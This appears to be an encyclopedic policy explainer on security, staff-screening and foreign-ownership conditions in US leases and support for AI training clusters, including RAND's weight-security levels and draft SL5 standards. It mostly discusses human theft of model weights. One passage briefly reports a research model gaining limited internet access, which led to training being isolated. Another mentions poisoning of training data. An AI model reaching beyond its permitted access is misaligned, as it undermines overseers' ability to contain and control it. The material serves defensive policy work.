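# Security, Staff Screening and Foreign-Ownership Conditions on Publicly Supported AI Compute

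## Publicly supported AI compute and the threats to it

Publicly supported AI compute is computing capacity for artificial intelligence that a government helps to create by leasing land, paying or lending money, forgoing tax, or granting a permission the builder needs. In return, the government can set security conditions, which require the operator to protect a site, its computer systems, its people or its ownership in a specified way. The same lease or loan may also include terms on wages or clean power.

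### Training clusters and model weights

Most of the concern is about training clusters, large groups of linked AI chips that work together to train a model. Their size is usually measured in electric power. The research group Epoch AI tracks the large sites through satellite images and permits. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest in November 2026 was at New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 megawatts for the computing hardware alone. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a typical capital cost of roughly $30 billion per gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) of total facility power, which includes cooling and other overheads.

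The company that owns a cluster is often not the one that trains models on it. In Epoch AI's list of sites, Amazon owns New Carlisle and the AI developer Anthropic uses it, while Oracle owns a site at Abilene, Texas, that OpenAI uses. A lease binds whoever signs it, so a condition about protecting models can bind an owner that never handles them.

Training a model means adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model's answers are good. The US government defined a weight as "a numerical parameter within an AI model that helps determine the model's outputs" in Executive Order 14141 (Federal Register, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, 2025), which President Biden signed in January 2025 and President Trump revoked that July. The weights of a leading model make up a file terabytes in size, and anyone who can copy the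 file can run the model.

RAND (2024), a US policy research organization, pointed out that a model's weights are valuable because they are the product of all the expensive inputs: computing, training data and improvements in method. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word), so GPT-4's training bill would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. Someone who steals the weights pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but that is a smaller secret and harder to keep, and the thief may be able to work it out from the weights.

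Copying a model's weights therefore transfers most of that model's value, but helps less with the next one. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, distinguish the weight file, which gives a thief "immediate, deployable capability", from the know-how behind it, which a thief with chips and engineers can reuse for several generations of models. They judge some know-how to be worth more than any single model, and it can leak in a conversation. A condition that protects only the file does not prevent that loss. Where a developer publishes its weights for anyone to download, there is no point in guarding the copies.

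### Forms of support

| Form | What the government provides | Its hold over the operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Land lease | A site, often with faster permits | It can end the lease |
| Grant | Cash that the operator keeps | It can stop payments or demand money back (a clawback) |
| Loan or guarantee | Credit, or a promise to repay the lender | It can declare a default |
| Tax credit | A lower tax bill | It can reclaim the credit |
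| Equity | Cash in exchange for shares | It can vote as an owner |
| Export permission | Leave to buy controlled chips | It can refuse or withdraw the permission |

The United States offers most of these. *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, President Trump's order of July 2025, directed the Commerce Secretary to start a financial support initiative that could include loans, guarantees, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements (promises to buy what a project produces). It also directed the Interior and Energy departments to offer sites on federal land, and the Defense Secretary to lease land on military bases where he saw fit. A data center project qualifies if it adds more than 100 megawatts of load or if its sponsor commits at least $500 million.

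The chip deals with the Persian Gulf states, by contrast, give Gulf companies permission to buy American chips with their own money, not a subsidy. In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the Commerce Department authorized G42, an Emirati AI company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, reported the approvals on November 19, 2025. Permission is still a form of support, because a large cluster of American chips in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh is not possible without it. But the US government has no public money to claw back, and its leverage weakens once the chips have arrived.

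### Four threats

The first threat is intrusion by outsiders, either over a network or in person. The public evidence is better for the utilities around AI sites than for the sites themselves, partly because operators seldom have to report break-ins. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) describes the case of Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. US officials concluded in 2024 that China had kept access to American communications, energy, transport and water networks for at least five years, in order to disrupt them in a conflict over Taiwan. The group spent ten months inside one small-town electricity and water utility in Massachusetts. A cluster that depends on such a utility can lose power without anyone touching its own systems. Attackers can also target a cluster's cooling. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's client alert,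 cites an attack from October 2026 in which intruders took over refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets and raised the temperature.

AI data centers also face theft and military attack. Wilkins (2026), in *Thieves Are Making a Fortune Heisting AI Data Center Equipment*, reported expert estimates of more than $100 million in stolen components since June. In March 2026, drone strikes hit or damaged three Amazon facilities in the UAE and Bahrain. The condition meant to counter intrusion requires compliance with technical standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security, which should help against hackers and burglars but will do little against drone strikes.

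Insiders can use their authorized access to steal, to sabotage or to help someone else do so. American Security Project cites industry surveys in which insider breaches are five times as frequent as those by outsiders, though the ratio probably depends heavily on what firms count as a breach. The 20 experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted about know-how rated human intelligence methods as highly feasible for attackers at every skill level, including amateurs. They also saw a major risk in well-meaning employees who talk too freely. The corresponding condition of public support is staff screening, usually combined with limits on what each person can access. American Security Project notes that no general federal rule requires background checks or clearances for people who work in AI data centers, although sites that host federal systems in the commercial cloud must meet some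 physical-security requirements. A screening condition would therefore be a new obligation for most private sites.

Ownership is the third route, and it doesn't require anyone to break a law. A shareholder with votes or a board seat can influence the operator's choice of suppliers, managers or customers. The same shareholder also receives information in the ordinary course of business, such as board papers, expansion plans and perhaps the results of a security audit. A small stake may give very little influence but plenty of information, so a cap on the percentage alone misses part of the problem. Ownership conditions therefore make the operator disclose its investors and restrict what some of them may own, decide or see. Under the Federal Register text of the revoked Biden order, for example, lessees were to report the sources of their capital and limit the involvement of anyone whom the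 Defense or Energy Secretary considered a security risk.

The last threat is diversion, in which chips or computing time reach someone the government meant to exclude. Hardware is usually diverted through shell companies. The Institute for Progress (2025), a Washington think tank, analyzed an exemption then in US export rules that let most foreign firms receive up to 1,700 advanced chips each without a license. Sixty shell companies could have used it to gather about 100,000 chips, as many as the largest data centers then under construction would hold. Computing time is even easier to divert, because a front company can rent chips over the internet without moving them. Conditions against diversion require the operator to account for its chips, check who its customers are and find out how they use the machines. WilmerHale advises developers to plan such checks on tenants and cloud customers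 from the start.

In practice, the four threats overlap. A foreign owner can recommend an engineer who becomes an insider once hired, and an investor can turn out to own a customer. An operator that assigns each threat to a separate department may miss both connections.

### A hypothetical cluster

Suppose a company leases federal land and builds a 300-megawatt training cluster on it. Four hundred people can enter the halls or log in to the systems. A foreign sovereign fund (a state-owned investment fund) owns 20% of the company and appoints one member of its board.

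If the 300 megawatts are total facility power, the site would cost about $9 billion at Epoch AI's rate and exceed both thresholds in Trump's July 2025 order. The project would be large but no longer extraordinary, at about a quarter of the size of New Carlisle.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 400 people with access has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of turning against the operator. The chance that at least one does so is then about 33% within a year and about 86% within five years. If only 100 people have access, the one-year figure falls to about 10%. Nobody knows the true rate, and people do not turn independently of one another, but giving fewer people access still lowers the risk, and can do as much as stricter vetting.

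### What a condition consists of

The obvious condition for this site is that the operator must screen everyone with access. That states a duty, but it also needs a standard, a way to check compliance and a penalty. Without a standard, a $50 criminal-records search and a months-long federal clearance investigation both count as screening. To check compliance, someone has to look at the files, and it matters whether that is the operator, an auditor the operator pays, or a government inspector. Smaller penalties are more credible than eviction, the largest one available here, which may be the least useful because the operator knows that a government is unlikely to evict a $9 billion cluster over 12 missing background checks.

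In actual conditions, some of these parts tend to be better developed than others. The Biden order set a broad duty to follow security standards and left officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology to identify which ones. In the Gulf approvals of November 2025, the companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and the Commerce Department promised continuous monitoring by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), its export-control office. The department's statement did not set out the requirements, and the Middle East Institute (2026) urged it to publish them. Until it does, outsiders cannot judge how strict the requirements are, even if BIS monitors compliance diligently.

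### The case for conditions and the case against

The main argument for these conditions is that the public should not help pay for technology that a rival then steals. The Institute for Progress frames this as a market failure. A developer that spends enough to keep out top Chinese state hackers risks falling behind competitors that don't, so all of them spend too little, and much of the damage from a theft would fall on the country rather than the firm. It argues that faster permits and easier finance can make up for the cost of security, so the government should give them only to firms that accept the requirements.

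Attaching conditions to public support works if the support is worth more to a firm than the burden of meeting them. A company that can find private land and money may decline the support. The conditions then bind only the firms that needed it, which are not necessarily the ones with the most valuable model weights.

Critics can first object that conditions cause delay. Epoch AI finds that the record size for an AI data center has doubled every seven months since 2024, so a site that would have set the record would be half the size of the largest if it opened seven months late. That would be a serious setback, but only if security caused the delay. American Security Project identifies power supply as the tightest constraint, with an estimated 60% of the capacity planned for 2027 stalled in May 2026. An operator can design its security and vet its staff while it waits for a grid connection.

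The burden depends on how strict the condition is. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find that the two lowest of five security levels for protecting know-how impose little burden and match good industry practice. The top two require isolated and shielded rooms, government-standard vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. These measures would change how a company works, and some may be impossible without the government's help. The objection is therefore strong mainly against the strictest conditions.

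Keeping talent is a harder problem, because a majority of PhD-level AI researchers in the United States are foreign-born, according to the Institute for Progress, which supports both tight security and more immigration. A citizens-only rule would exclude many of the researchers whose work makes the cluster worth protecting. Screening based on a person's conduct and contacts could keep most of the foreign-born researchers.

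Foreign-ownership conditions may also deter investment. BIS valued Emirati direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a rule that loosened export controls for that country. It gave no breakdown, so the share that goes into AI is unclear, but the sums at single sites can be large. If shareholders paid the full cost of the hypothetical cluster, the sovereign fund's 20% would come to $1.8 billion. A fund barred from voting on important matters or reading the board papers might still invest for the return. If it declines, the company has to raise the $1.8 billion elsewhere or ask the government for it.

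## Security terms for data centers on US federal land

Executive Order 14141, which President Biden signed in January 2025, contains the most detailed security conditions the US government has drafted for AI computing. It directed the secretaries of Defense and Energy to each find at least three sites, if possible, and lease them to companies that would build and run "frontier" AI data centers there by the end of 2027. The order defines a frontier data center as one that can train a model about as good as the best models of the time.

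### Executive Order 14141

Applicants had to describe the AI training they planned for the site and submit a plan of "lab-security measures, including personnel and material access requirements". The Federal Register text defines those measures broadly, as any step to detect, prevent or mitigate a threat to the data center's operation or to the information stored in it. But section 4(e), which governed applications, set no minimum. An application could be complete whether it offered government-style vetting for everyone who entered the halls or just a badge reader.

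Section 4(g)(iv) also made security one of sixteen criteria for choosing winners. The others included financing, water use, labor standards and the effect on electricity bills. The order assigned no weights to the criteria, so a bidder with mediocre security could win on other grounds.

The lease terms in section 4(h) were firmer because they would have applied whatever the winner had proposed. Section 4(h)(iv) required lessees to follow cyber, physical and supply-chain security standards that explicitly covered model weights. The standards also covered weights that a lessee handled elsewhere as part of its work at the site. Officials were to choose them from existing standards.

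Clause 4(h)(v) required the data center's owner or operator to sign a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute, a federal body that tested AI models, so that the institute could help assess the national-security risks of models developed or run there. The clause did not require models to pass any test or give the institute power to stop a company from training or releasing one.

The investor clause, 4(h)(vi), was the broadest. The duty to report sources of capital also covered the AI models that ran in the buildings. The Secretaries' power to limit an investor's involvement had no ownership threshold and no list of countries, so it applied to a 1% shareholder from Ohio as well as a Chinese state bank. In the hypothetical cluster, the Defense Secretary could have accepted the sovereign fund's 20% stake, told the company to remove the fund from its board, or excluded the fund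 altogether. This flexibility helps the government because adversaries can restructure their holdings to stay under a fixed limit, but it means the company has to raise $9 billion without knowing which shareholders the government will accept.

Section 4(i) also required that, within a year, the Defense Secretary issue regulations protecting the computing equipment on Defense Department sites and the Energy Secretary impose substantively the same requirements. The regulations had to include penalties for breaches and the "high-impact" standards from FedRAMP, the government's program for vetting the cloud services it uses.

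Much of this depended on the Secretaries' judgment. The application requirements and selection criteria applied only as far as the Secretaries agreed they promoted "national defense, national security, or the public interest". The lease terms applied only as far as they were consistent with those aims and with each department's legal powers. A Secretary who found the investor reports too burdensome could probably have dropped them.

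The order also left unclear whether it bound the AI developer. It allowed one company to own a data center and another to operate it, and it bound private companies that contract with the Defense or Energy department. A developer that only rented the cluster might have no contract with the government. The company leasing the federal land would then have to require the developer to protect model weights in its own contract with the developer.

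Bids would have closed by about the end of April 2025, but the departments had until June 30 to work out the lease framework. Applicants might therefore have had to design and price their security before they knew which standards would apply.

### Executive Order 14318

President Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, through Executive Order 14318. By then the Department of Energy had asked companies for information about building on its land, in a notice it described as for planning only. Its first solicitation came in September and the Air Force's in October, so no bidder seems to have been offered the Biden order's terms.

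The new order's only security condition on leases is that the Defense Secretary is to lease land on military bases "subject to security and force protection considerations". Force protection is the military's term for keeping its own people, equipment and facilities safe. The phrase mainly concerns the danger that a data center poses to the base, whereas the Biden order dealt mainly with dangers to the data center and the models in it. The corresponding paragraph on land that the Energy and Interior departments manage has no security clause. The order does not mention model weights, staff access, investors or model testing.

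Agencies remain free to add conditions of their own, and the results vary.

| Solicitation | Security plan | Staff access | Foreign ownership |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Energy Department, Oak Ridge (September 2025) | Required, with reviews for the life of the lease | Left to the plan | US majority, disclosure, ban on listed entities |
| Air Force, five bases (October 2025) | Not in the public notice | Base rules only if a separate perimeter is not feasible | Not in the public notice |
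| Army, four bases (January 2026) | Required | Not in the public notice | Not in the public notice |
| Air Force, Alaska (April 2026) | Unspecified "security standards" | Separate entrances possible | Unspecified "national security provisions" |

Model weights do not appear in Oak Ridge's security-plan requirement or in the public notices for the four Army bases and five Air Force bases. However, a public notice is only part of a solicitation, and the attachments may contain more.

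### The Energy Department's four sites

The Energy Department offered land at four of its nuclear sites. The deadlines were November 2025 for Idaho National Laboratory, December for Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Savannah River in South Carolina, and January 2026 for Paducah in Kentucky, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. Idaho offered up to 100,000 acres, according to Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects*, compared with about 245 at Oak Ridge. The Oak Ridge solicitation describes its foreign-ownership terms in detail, but the other three solicitations may differ.

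Under the Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), a bidder must be a US company with majority domestic ownership and control. It must certify that no participant is an "entity of concern" (mainly companies on government lists, such as the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies and the Commerce Department's export blacklist). It must also disclose its foreign connections and update the disclosure within 15 business days of learning of a change. The department reviews foreign influence for the life of the lease. It can demand that a person or company leave the project, and it can terminate the lease if it cannot otherwise reduce a serious risk, with no right of appeal for the company.

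A list of possible mandatory clauses goes further, and would require the lessee to notify the department in advance of new loans or investments from a "foreign country of concern" (a group that includes China and Russia), and of equipment with source code written in such a country. The lessee would also have to report any change to its board, along with the citizenship and voting rights of every director and the names of any board observers. Including observers is sensible because they usually read the same papers as directors, even though they have no vote.

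The hypothetical company would meet the ownership test because its sovereign fund holds only 20%. A fund with 49% could also meet it if Americans kept control. The department could still decide that either fund's influence was too great. The result is closer to the Biden order's investor clause than one would expect from Executive Order 14318, which has no such clause. The fixed 50% line and the published lists give a bidder some idea of whether it would qualify.

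Bidders must also submit a Security Plan for cyber, physical, supply-chain and other risks. The department expects to refine the plan with the winner using existing standards. If a foreign investor could bring the deal under CFIUS review, bidders must explain how they will handle the filing.

The Security Plan carries little weight in the competition. It is one of 17 items in the project plan, which is one of the two least important of five factors. The most important are the return to the government and the bidder's finances. Willingness to comply with security requirements also counts under the bidder's experience, which ranks in the middle. A strong Security Plan is therefore unlikely to win a lease, but a bad enough one can still rule a bidder out, because the department may eliminate a bidder whose risks it cannot reduce.

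The Security Plan requirement sets no standard for screening staff. A data center on the parcel beside Oak Ridge National Laboratory would not be behind the laboratory's gates, because the parcel lies outside the fenced area and has no access restrictions. The other parcel adjoins a history museum with daily visitors. The department can require the lessee to build a fence at the lessee's expense. It also reserves the right to enter the property at reasonable times, which could help it check compliance if it sends someone who knows what to look for.

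### The Air Force and the base fence

Everyone who works on a military base normally has to satisfy its security rules, so the armed services had to decide whether those rules would cover data center staff. In October 2025 the Air Force offered more than 3,000 acres on bases in Arizona, California, Georgia, New Jersey and Tennessee for data centers that would serve mainly commercial customers. About two-thirds of the land is at Edwards Air Force Base in California, where the service tests aircraft, according to Defense One's *The Air Force wants to put private AI data centers*.

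The U.S. Air Force will try to "move the fence", drawing a new perimeter so that the data center has its own entrance, separate from the base, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions*. Construction workers and data center employees will have to meet base security requirements only where this is not feasible.

Moving the base fence so that the data center sits outside it makes sense, because the base no longer has to admit hundreds of strangers every day and the developer avoids queues at the gate. But it also removes the only staff screening that the data center was certain to have. This loss is limited because base checks would have been a poor substitute for proper vetting. They control who enters the site, and much of the danger to model weights comes from people who can log in remotely. A developer outside the fence still needs its own screening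 rule. The U.S. Air Force notice covers the minimum project size, the rent and the service's claim on any power generated on site, but it does not contain a screening rule.

Stacie Pettyjohn, who directs the defense program at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, objected to the whole idea. She told Defense One that with so many people on a base, "there is a lot of room for potential espionage", as well as sabotage. She was also concerned about private companies' access to nearby training exercises and test facilities, and doubted that the government would ever regain control of the land. A spokesperson for the service replied that it would "ensure the proper security precautions are taken to protect the installation and its assets".

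That promise includes no specific precaution. The new fence addresses part of Pettyjohn's objection by keeping data center staff out of the hangars, but it does little to prevent observation. An intelligence service that places one employee in a building beside the runway at Edwards could watch test flights for years, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Invites AI Firms to Build up to 12 Data Centers* gives the possible lease length as 50 years. The spokesperson's answer also covers only the base, so the developer would be responsible for stopping a spy from copying an AI model.

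The Air Force's second offer, in April 2026, covered 4,700 acres in twelve parcels on three Alaskan bases. A contract database's summary of the U.S. Air Force's *RFLP Artificial Intelligence (AI) Data Center Development* (2026) lists dedicated access points for lessees, a government right to terminate, and the security standards and national security provisions shown in the table. The summary does not explain what those provisions require. The Air Force prefers rent tied to the project's revenue, which could make a threat to terminate less credible because it would lose its share of that revenue if it shut a tenant down.

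### The Army's two rounds

The Army opened its first round in January 2026, offering land at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, Fort Bragg in North Carolina, and Fort Bliss and Fort Hood in Texas. The U.S. Army's *Enhanced use lease for commercial data centers* (2026) gives the objective as "to maximize the financial return". DefenseScoop's *Army looks to lease out land on 4 military installations* reported that bidders had to submit a security plan for cyber, physical, supply-chain and other risks. The wording of this requirement is nearly identical to that in the Oak Ridge solicitation.

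The Army attached a sample 50-year lease and told bidders that its substantive terms were not open to negotiation. Fixing the terms in advance helps protect security conditions, since no bidder can bargain them away. It would also make a condition left out of the sample hard to add later, although the Army reserved the right to change the solicitation at any time.

In March 2026 the Army conditionally selected two companies to build data centers. The investment firm Carlyle would build on about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss. CyrusOne, a data center company jointly owned by funds that KKR and BlackRock manage, would build on about 1,201 acres at Dugway. Such investment funds often raise money from foreign pension and sovereign funds, so a rule on disclosing investors would matter more here than at a site owned by a single American technology company. The U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement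 with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026) states that the companies are responsible for financing, building, running and eventually removing the data centers, but it does not mention conditions on investors or staff.

The Army described the deal as "not yet final" and said the next step was exclusive negotiations over "lease and other terms". It is unclear whether either company has signed since. The Energy Department hoped to finish its Oak Ridge negotiations within 90 days of the bid deadline, by about the start of March 2026, but it could extend them. It is also unclear whether they produced a lease. Until the text of a signed lease is public, the solicitations are the best guide to the terms, though an imperfect one, because the parties can make a security plan much stricter or looser after selection.

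The Army issued its next request on November 19, according to J News Network's *Army offers land at nine bases for power plants and data centers* (2026). Cook (2026), in *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*, reported that it covers nine bases in nine states, offers 25-year leases that the Army may extend, and has a deadline of January 18, 2027. This time the Army mainly wants power plants. Wilkins (2026), in *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*, quotes its statement that it will not consider proposals for a data center alone. The developer must also be able to keep the base running for 14 days if the public grid fails, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers*. This security condition is demanding, but it protects the base's electricity supply. Wilkins mentions no terms on staff or foreign owners,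 though the solicitation may contain some.

### The applicant's choice

For a company that could build on private land instead, the federal site is worth its conditions only if:

(months gained − months lost to compliance) × value of a month + savings on rent > cost of compliance + extra cost of capital

Companies save almost nothing on rent by building on federal land. The law under which the military leases land requires at least fair market value. At Oak Ridge, a below-market lease could even make a project ineligible for an Energy Department loan guarantee, because the department's loan office generally cannot guarantee loans to projects that receive other federal support. Leases paid in cash at full market value are among the exceptions.

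Land is also a tiny part of the project's cost. If the hypothetical cluster needs 500 acres worth $50,000 each, the site is worth $25 million, or less than 0.3% of the $9 billion total. Getting the land for free would therefore cover little of the cost of security.

Most of the benefit must therefore come from opening sooner. Suppose each month gained is worth $75 million, one month's share of a 10% annual return on $9 billion. Suppose strict protection costs 2% of the construction budget ($180 million) plus $30 million a year, and delays the opening by three months. If the sovereign fund withdraws, the company must replace its $1.8 billion with money that costs two percentage points more, or $36 million a year. All these figures are assumptions, and the totals below cover ten years without discounting.

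| Conditions | Cost | Delay | Head start needed at $75 million a month | At $300 million a month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written plan and disclosures only | $15 million | None | 0.2 months | Under 0.1 months |
| Strict protection | $480 million | 3 months | 9.4 months | 4.6 months |
| Strict protection, and the fund withdraws | $840 million | 3 months | 14.2 months | 5.8 months |

The published terms look most like those in the first row, and almost any company that wanted the site would accept them for a one-week head start. For a developer in a close race, a month may be worth $300 million or more. The last column shows that, at $300 million a month, the developer would need a head start of 4.6 months to accept strict protection, and three of those months would offset the delay it causes. An agency that wants strict protection could therefore do more by vetting staff quickly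 than by contributing to the cost of guards.

It is unclear whether building on federal land saves time. Local zoning does not bind federal property inside Oak Ridge's city limits, although the Energy Department promises to coordinate with local governments. This could save months where residents resist. In an August 2026 poll that Cook cites, about three in five American adults opposed new data centers in their area. A developer at Oak Ridge that wants a nuclear reactor can also seek authorization from the Energy Department instead of a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and authorization may be faster.

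However, the government must complete an environmental review before a lease takes full effect, a step that many private projects avoid. The Army's schedule suggests that timing depends more on the site than on who owns the land. The Army selected the developers for Fort Bliss and Dugway on the same day, but it expected the first computing capacity at Fort Bliss in fiscal year 2027 and at Dugway in fiscal year 2029.

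The agencies also have less bargaining power than a landlord usually has. The Air Force required bidders for its first five bases to have built three AI data centers of at least 100 megawatts each within the past three years. This requirement excludes inexperienced developers, but the few companies that qualify are the ones best able to find land elsewhere.

Such companies lack electricity, and the leases do not supply it. At Oak Ridge the lessee must arrange and pay for its own grid connection, in Alaska the Air Force leaves the developer to arrange power, and in its latest round the Army expects the developer to bring a power plant. A government that offered a site with several hundred megawatts already connected could ask for far stricter security in return.

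## Physical and cyber security standards for clusters and model weights

The revoked Biden order directed officials to choose from existing security standards, and the Energy Department plans to do the same at Oak Ridge. Several government standards could go into such a contract, although they were designed for office networks and cloud services rather than training clusters. People in the field commonly judge how much protection a set of measures gives using a five-level scale that RAND published in 2024.

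### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, compiled 38 ways to steal model weights, and estimated how feasible each one was for five ranked classes of attacker. Each of its security levels is the protection needed to stop attackers of the same rank.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who pick targets at random | Multifactor login, access logs |
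| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept on servers only, guarded data centers, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Fewer places where weights are stored, restricted software for using them, two independent layers of defense |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption during computation, four layers |
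| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

Each security level includes the requirements of all lower levels. The levels do not cover insider threats until SL3, even though RAND considers insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. A single disgruntled engineer could therefore steal the weights of a company that fully meets SL2.

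At SL4 and above, the operator cannot trust software at the critical points. Leading states hold stocks of zero-days, flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about, so RAND wants the essential protections built into hardware. These hardware protections may change the data center's layout, so an agency that wants SL4 should specify it before construction starts.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND also described its lists as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A lease that required only "SL4" would risk a dispute over what the operator had promised, so the agency would have to write out the measures. The agency may soon have a better text to cite for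 SL3. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's agenda for a workshop on AI data center security (NIST, 2026) includes a talk by RAND's Jair Aguirre on an SL3 standard.

### Progress toward SL5

In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) has since set out part of a draft standard for it. The draft was written for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that includes security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data center operators. It assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

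The outer part of their design is a network with no connection to the outside world, where researchers and AI models can run experiments. Inside it are "weight enclaves", which hold the weights and run only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed. Each enclave must fit inside a single facility.

The task force wants leading developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. The March 2026 draft therefore covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* similarly proposes a national program to give the country the option of SL5 in case it becomes strategically important.

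Data centers that run finished models may already be able to meet SL5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents a design that builders could implement today with proven technology, including data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction. RAND recommends such centers for national security and emergency response. The finding does not apply to most training clusters, which are harder to isolate because researchers keep changing the code and bringing in new data.

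The leading developers' security levels are difficult to establish. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wrote in March 2025 that no AI training data center had reached SL4. *Security*, an undated talk on protecting data centers and model weights, estimates developers' levels because nobody states them publicly. It adds that some weights were still on researchers' laptops, which would fall short of SL2.

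Developers do disclose particular measures. Anthropic (2025), in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, announced that it required two people to authorize access to its weights and had begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems holding them. These measures were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. OpenAI (2026), in *Managing frontier AI risk*, reported in November that its frontier training now runs without live internet access. It had paused training of its most capable models in September after a research model gained limited internet access, so the purpose was probably to keep models off the internet, though the barrier also makes it harder for hackers to get in. But this is only one feature of SL5, and once a company releases a model, the weights have to run on servers that customers can reach.

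### Standards that a contract could cite

| Standard | Made for | What it covers | Main gap at an AI cluster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIST SP 800-53 | Federal computer systems | A large catalog of controls, from door locks to suppliers | Someone has to select the controls and fill in the blanks |
| FedRAMP High | Cloud services that hold the government's most sensitive unclassified data | A fixed selection from 800-53 | Applies to services the government uses, not to commercial training |
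| NIST SP 800-171 | Contractors that hold sensitive unclassified government information | Keeping that information confidential | Omits the weights unless the contract names them, and says little about sabotage |
| CMMC Level 3 | Defense contractors that state hackers are likely to target | 800-171 plus tougher controls and a government assessment | The same as for 800-171 |
| FIPS 140-3 | Encryption hardware and software | Whether the encryption works and protects its keys | Data that the chips have decrypted in order to compute |

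RAND includes 800-171 and CMMC Level 3 among the measures for SL3, and FedRAMP High among those for SL4. SL4 also requires hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption during computation and dozens of other measures, so meeting FedRAMP High alone is not enough to reach it.

The blanks in 800-53 matter because an organization can comply without applying a control to model weights. For example, one control requires two people to approve certain actions but lets each organization define which ones, so a lessee could comply by applying it only to changes in the payroll system. Thiergart and colleagues fill in such blanks in a draft "overlay" on 800-53, which keeps the original controls and adds values and guidance for AI. It applies the two-person rule to operations on the weights and the keys that protect them.

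Each standard also applies only within a boundary. A developer could satisfy NIST SP 800-171 on the network where it keeps government documents and store its weights on another network that the standard does not cover. The contract has to state that the weights are protected information wherever the developer stores them.

AI clusters also behave differently from the systems these standards cover. Guo and Tomlinson (2026) note in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft, that hardware in these dense clusters fails daily and sometimes hourly, and that one failed machine can halt a training run lasting weeks. Traditional audits check a system at a single point in time, but operators of AI clusters need continuous logs that do not slow the computation. Customers who share machines may also try to break into each other's partitions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center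 Security Standards for AI*, a survey of gaps in existing standards, adds the risk that an attacker sabotages a training run or poisons its data, against which standards focused on confidentiality offer little protection.

The federal government has begun work on more suitable standards. The Trump administration's July 2025 strategy, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers, under a heading on military and intelligence use. As of June 2026, agencies had not produced them, according to American Security Project. NIST published the draft by Guo and Tomlinson on July 27 and took comments until September 25. The draft covers only the computing environment and leaves the perimeter, building, supply chain and staff to a separate effort. It is voluntary for private companies, but *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*,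 a law firm's alert, suggests that its expectations may become part of federal procurement requirements.

Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 directs the Defense Department to develop a framework of cyber and physical security standards for the AI technology it acquires, building on schemes such as CMMC. The framework could bind a developer that sells models to the department, but probably not one that only rents a cluster on an Army base. According to American Security Project, Section 1543 requires a study by December 2026 of how to deter cyberattacks on defense data systems and the infrastructure that supports them. Neither section sets a security condition for data centers on military land.

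### The Institute for Progress proposal

In March 2025 the Institute for Progress proposed that the federal government help companies build AI clusters if they met security requirements. The government would designate "Special Compute Zones", where companies building clusters of at least 5 gigawatts would get faster permits and easier financing for power plants. The most advanced sites would have to meet adapted versions of CMMC Level 3, FedRAMP High, NIST SP 800-171 and FIPS 140-3.

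The institute acknowledged that these standards are incomplete and poorly targeted against the most sophisticated attackers. It therefore wanted the government to help builders and operators directly with security design, staff screening, monitoring, suppliers and penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break in. It also proposed that the Defense Department build and run a pilot SL4 cluster to find out what works.

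The direct help seems more valuable than the list of standards because a company cannot buy some of it. Thiergart and colleagues point out that only the government and its contractors have access to the strongest network encryption devices, which the National Security Agency certifies, and to a federal program of trusted chip manufacturers. RAND also expected that reaching SL5 would require help from the national security community. A lease could include this access.

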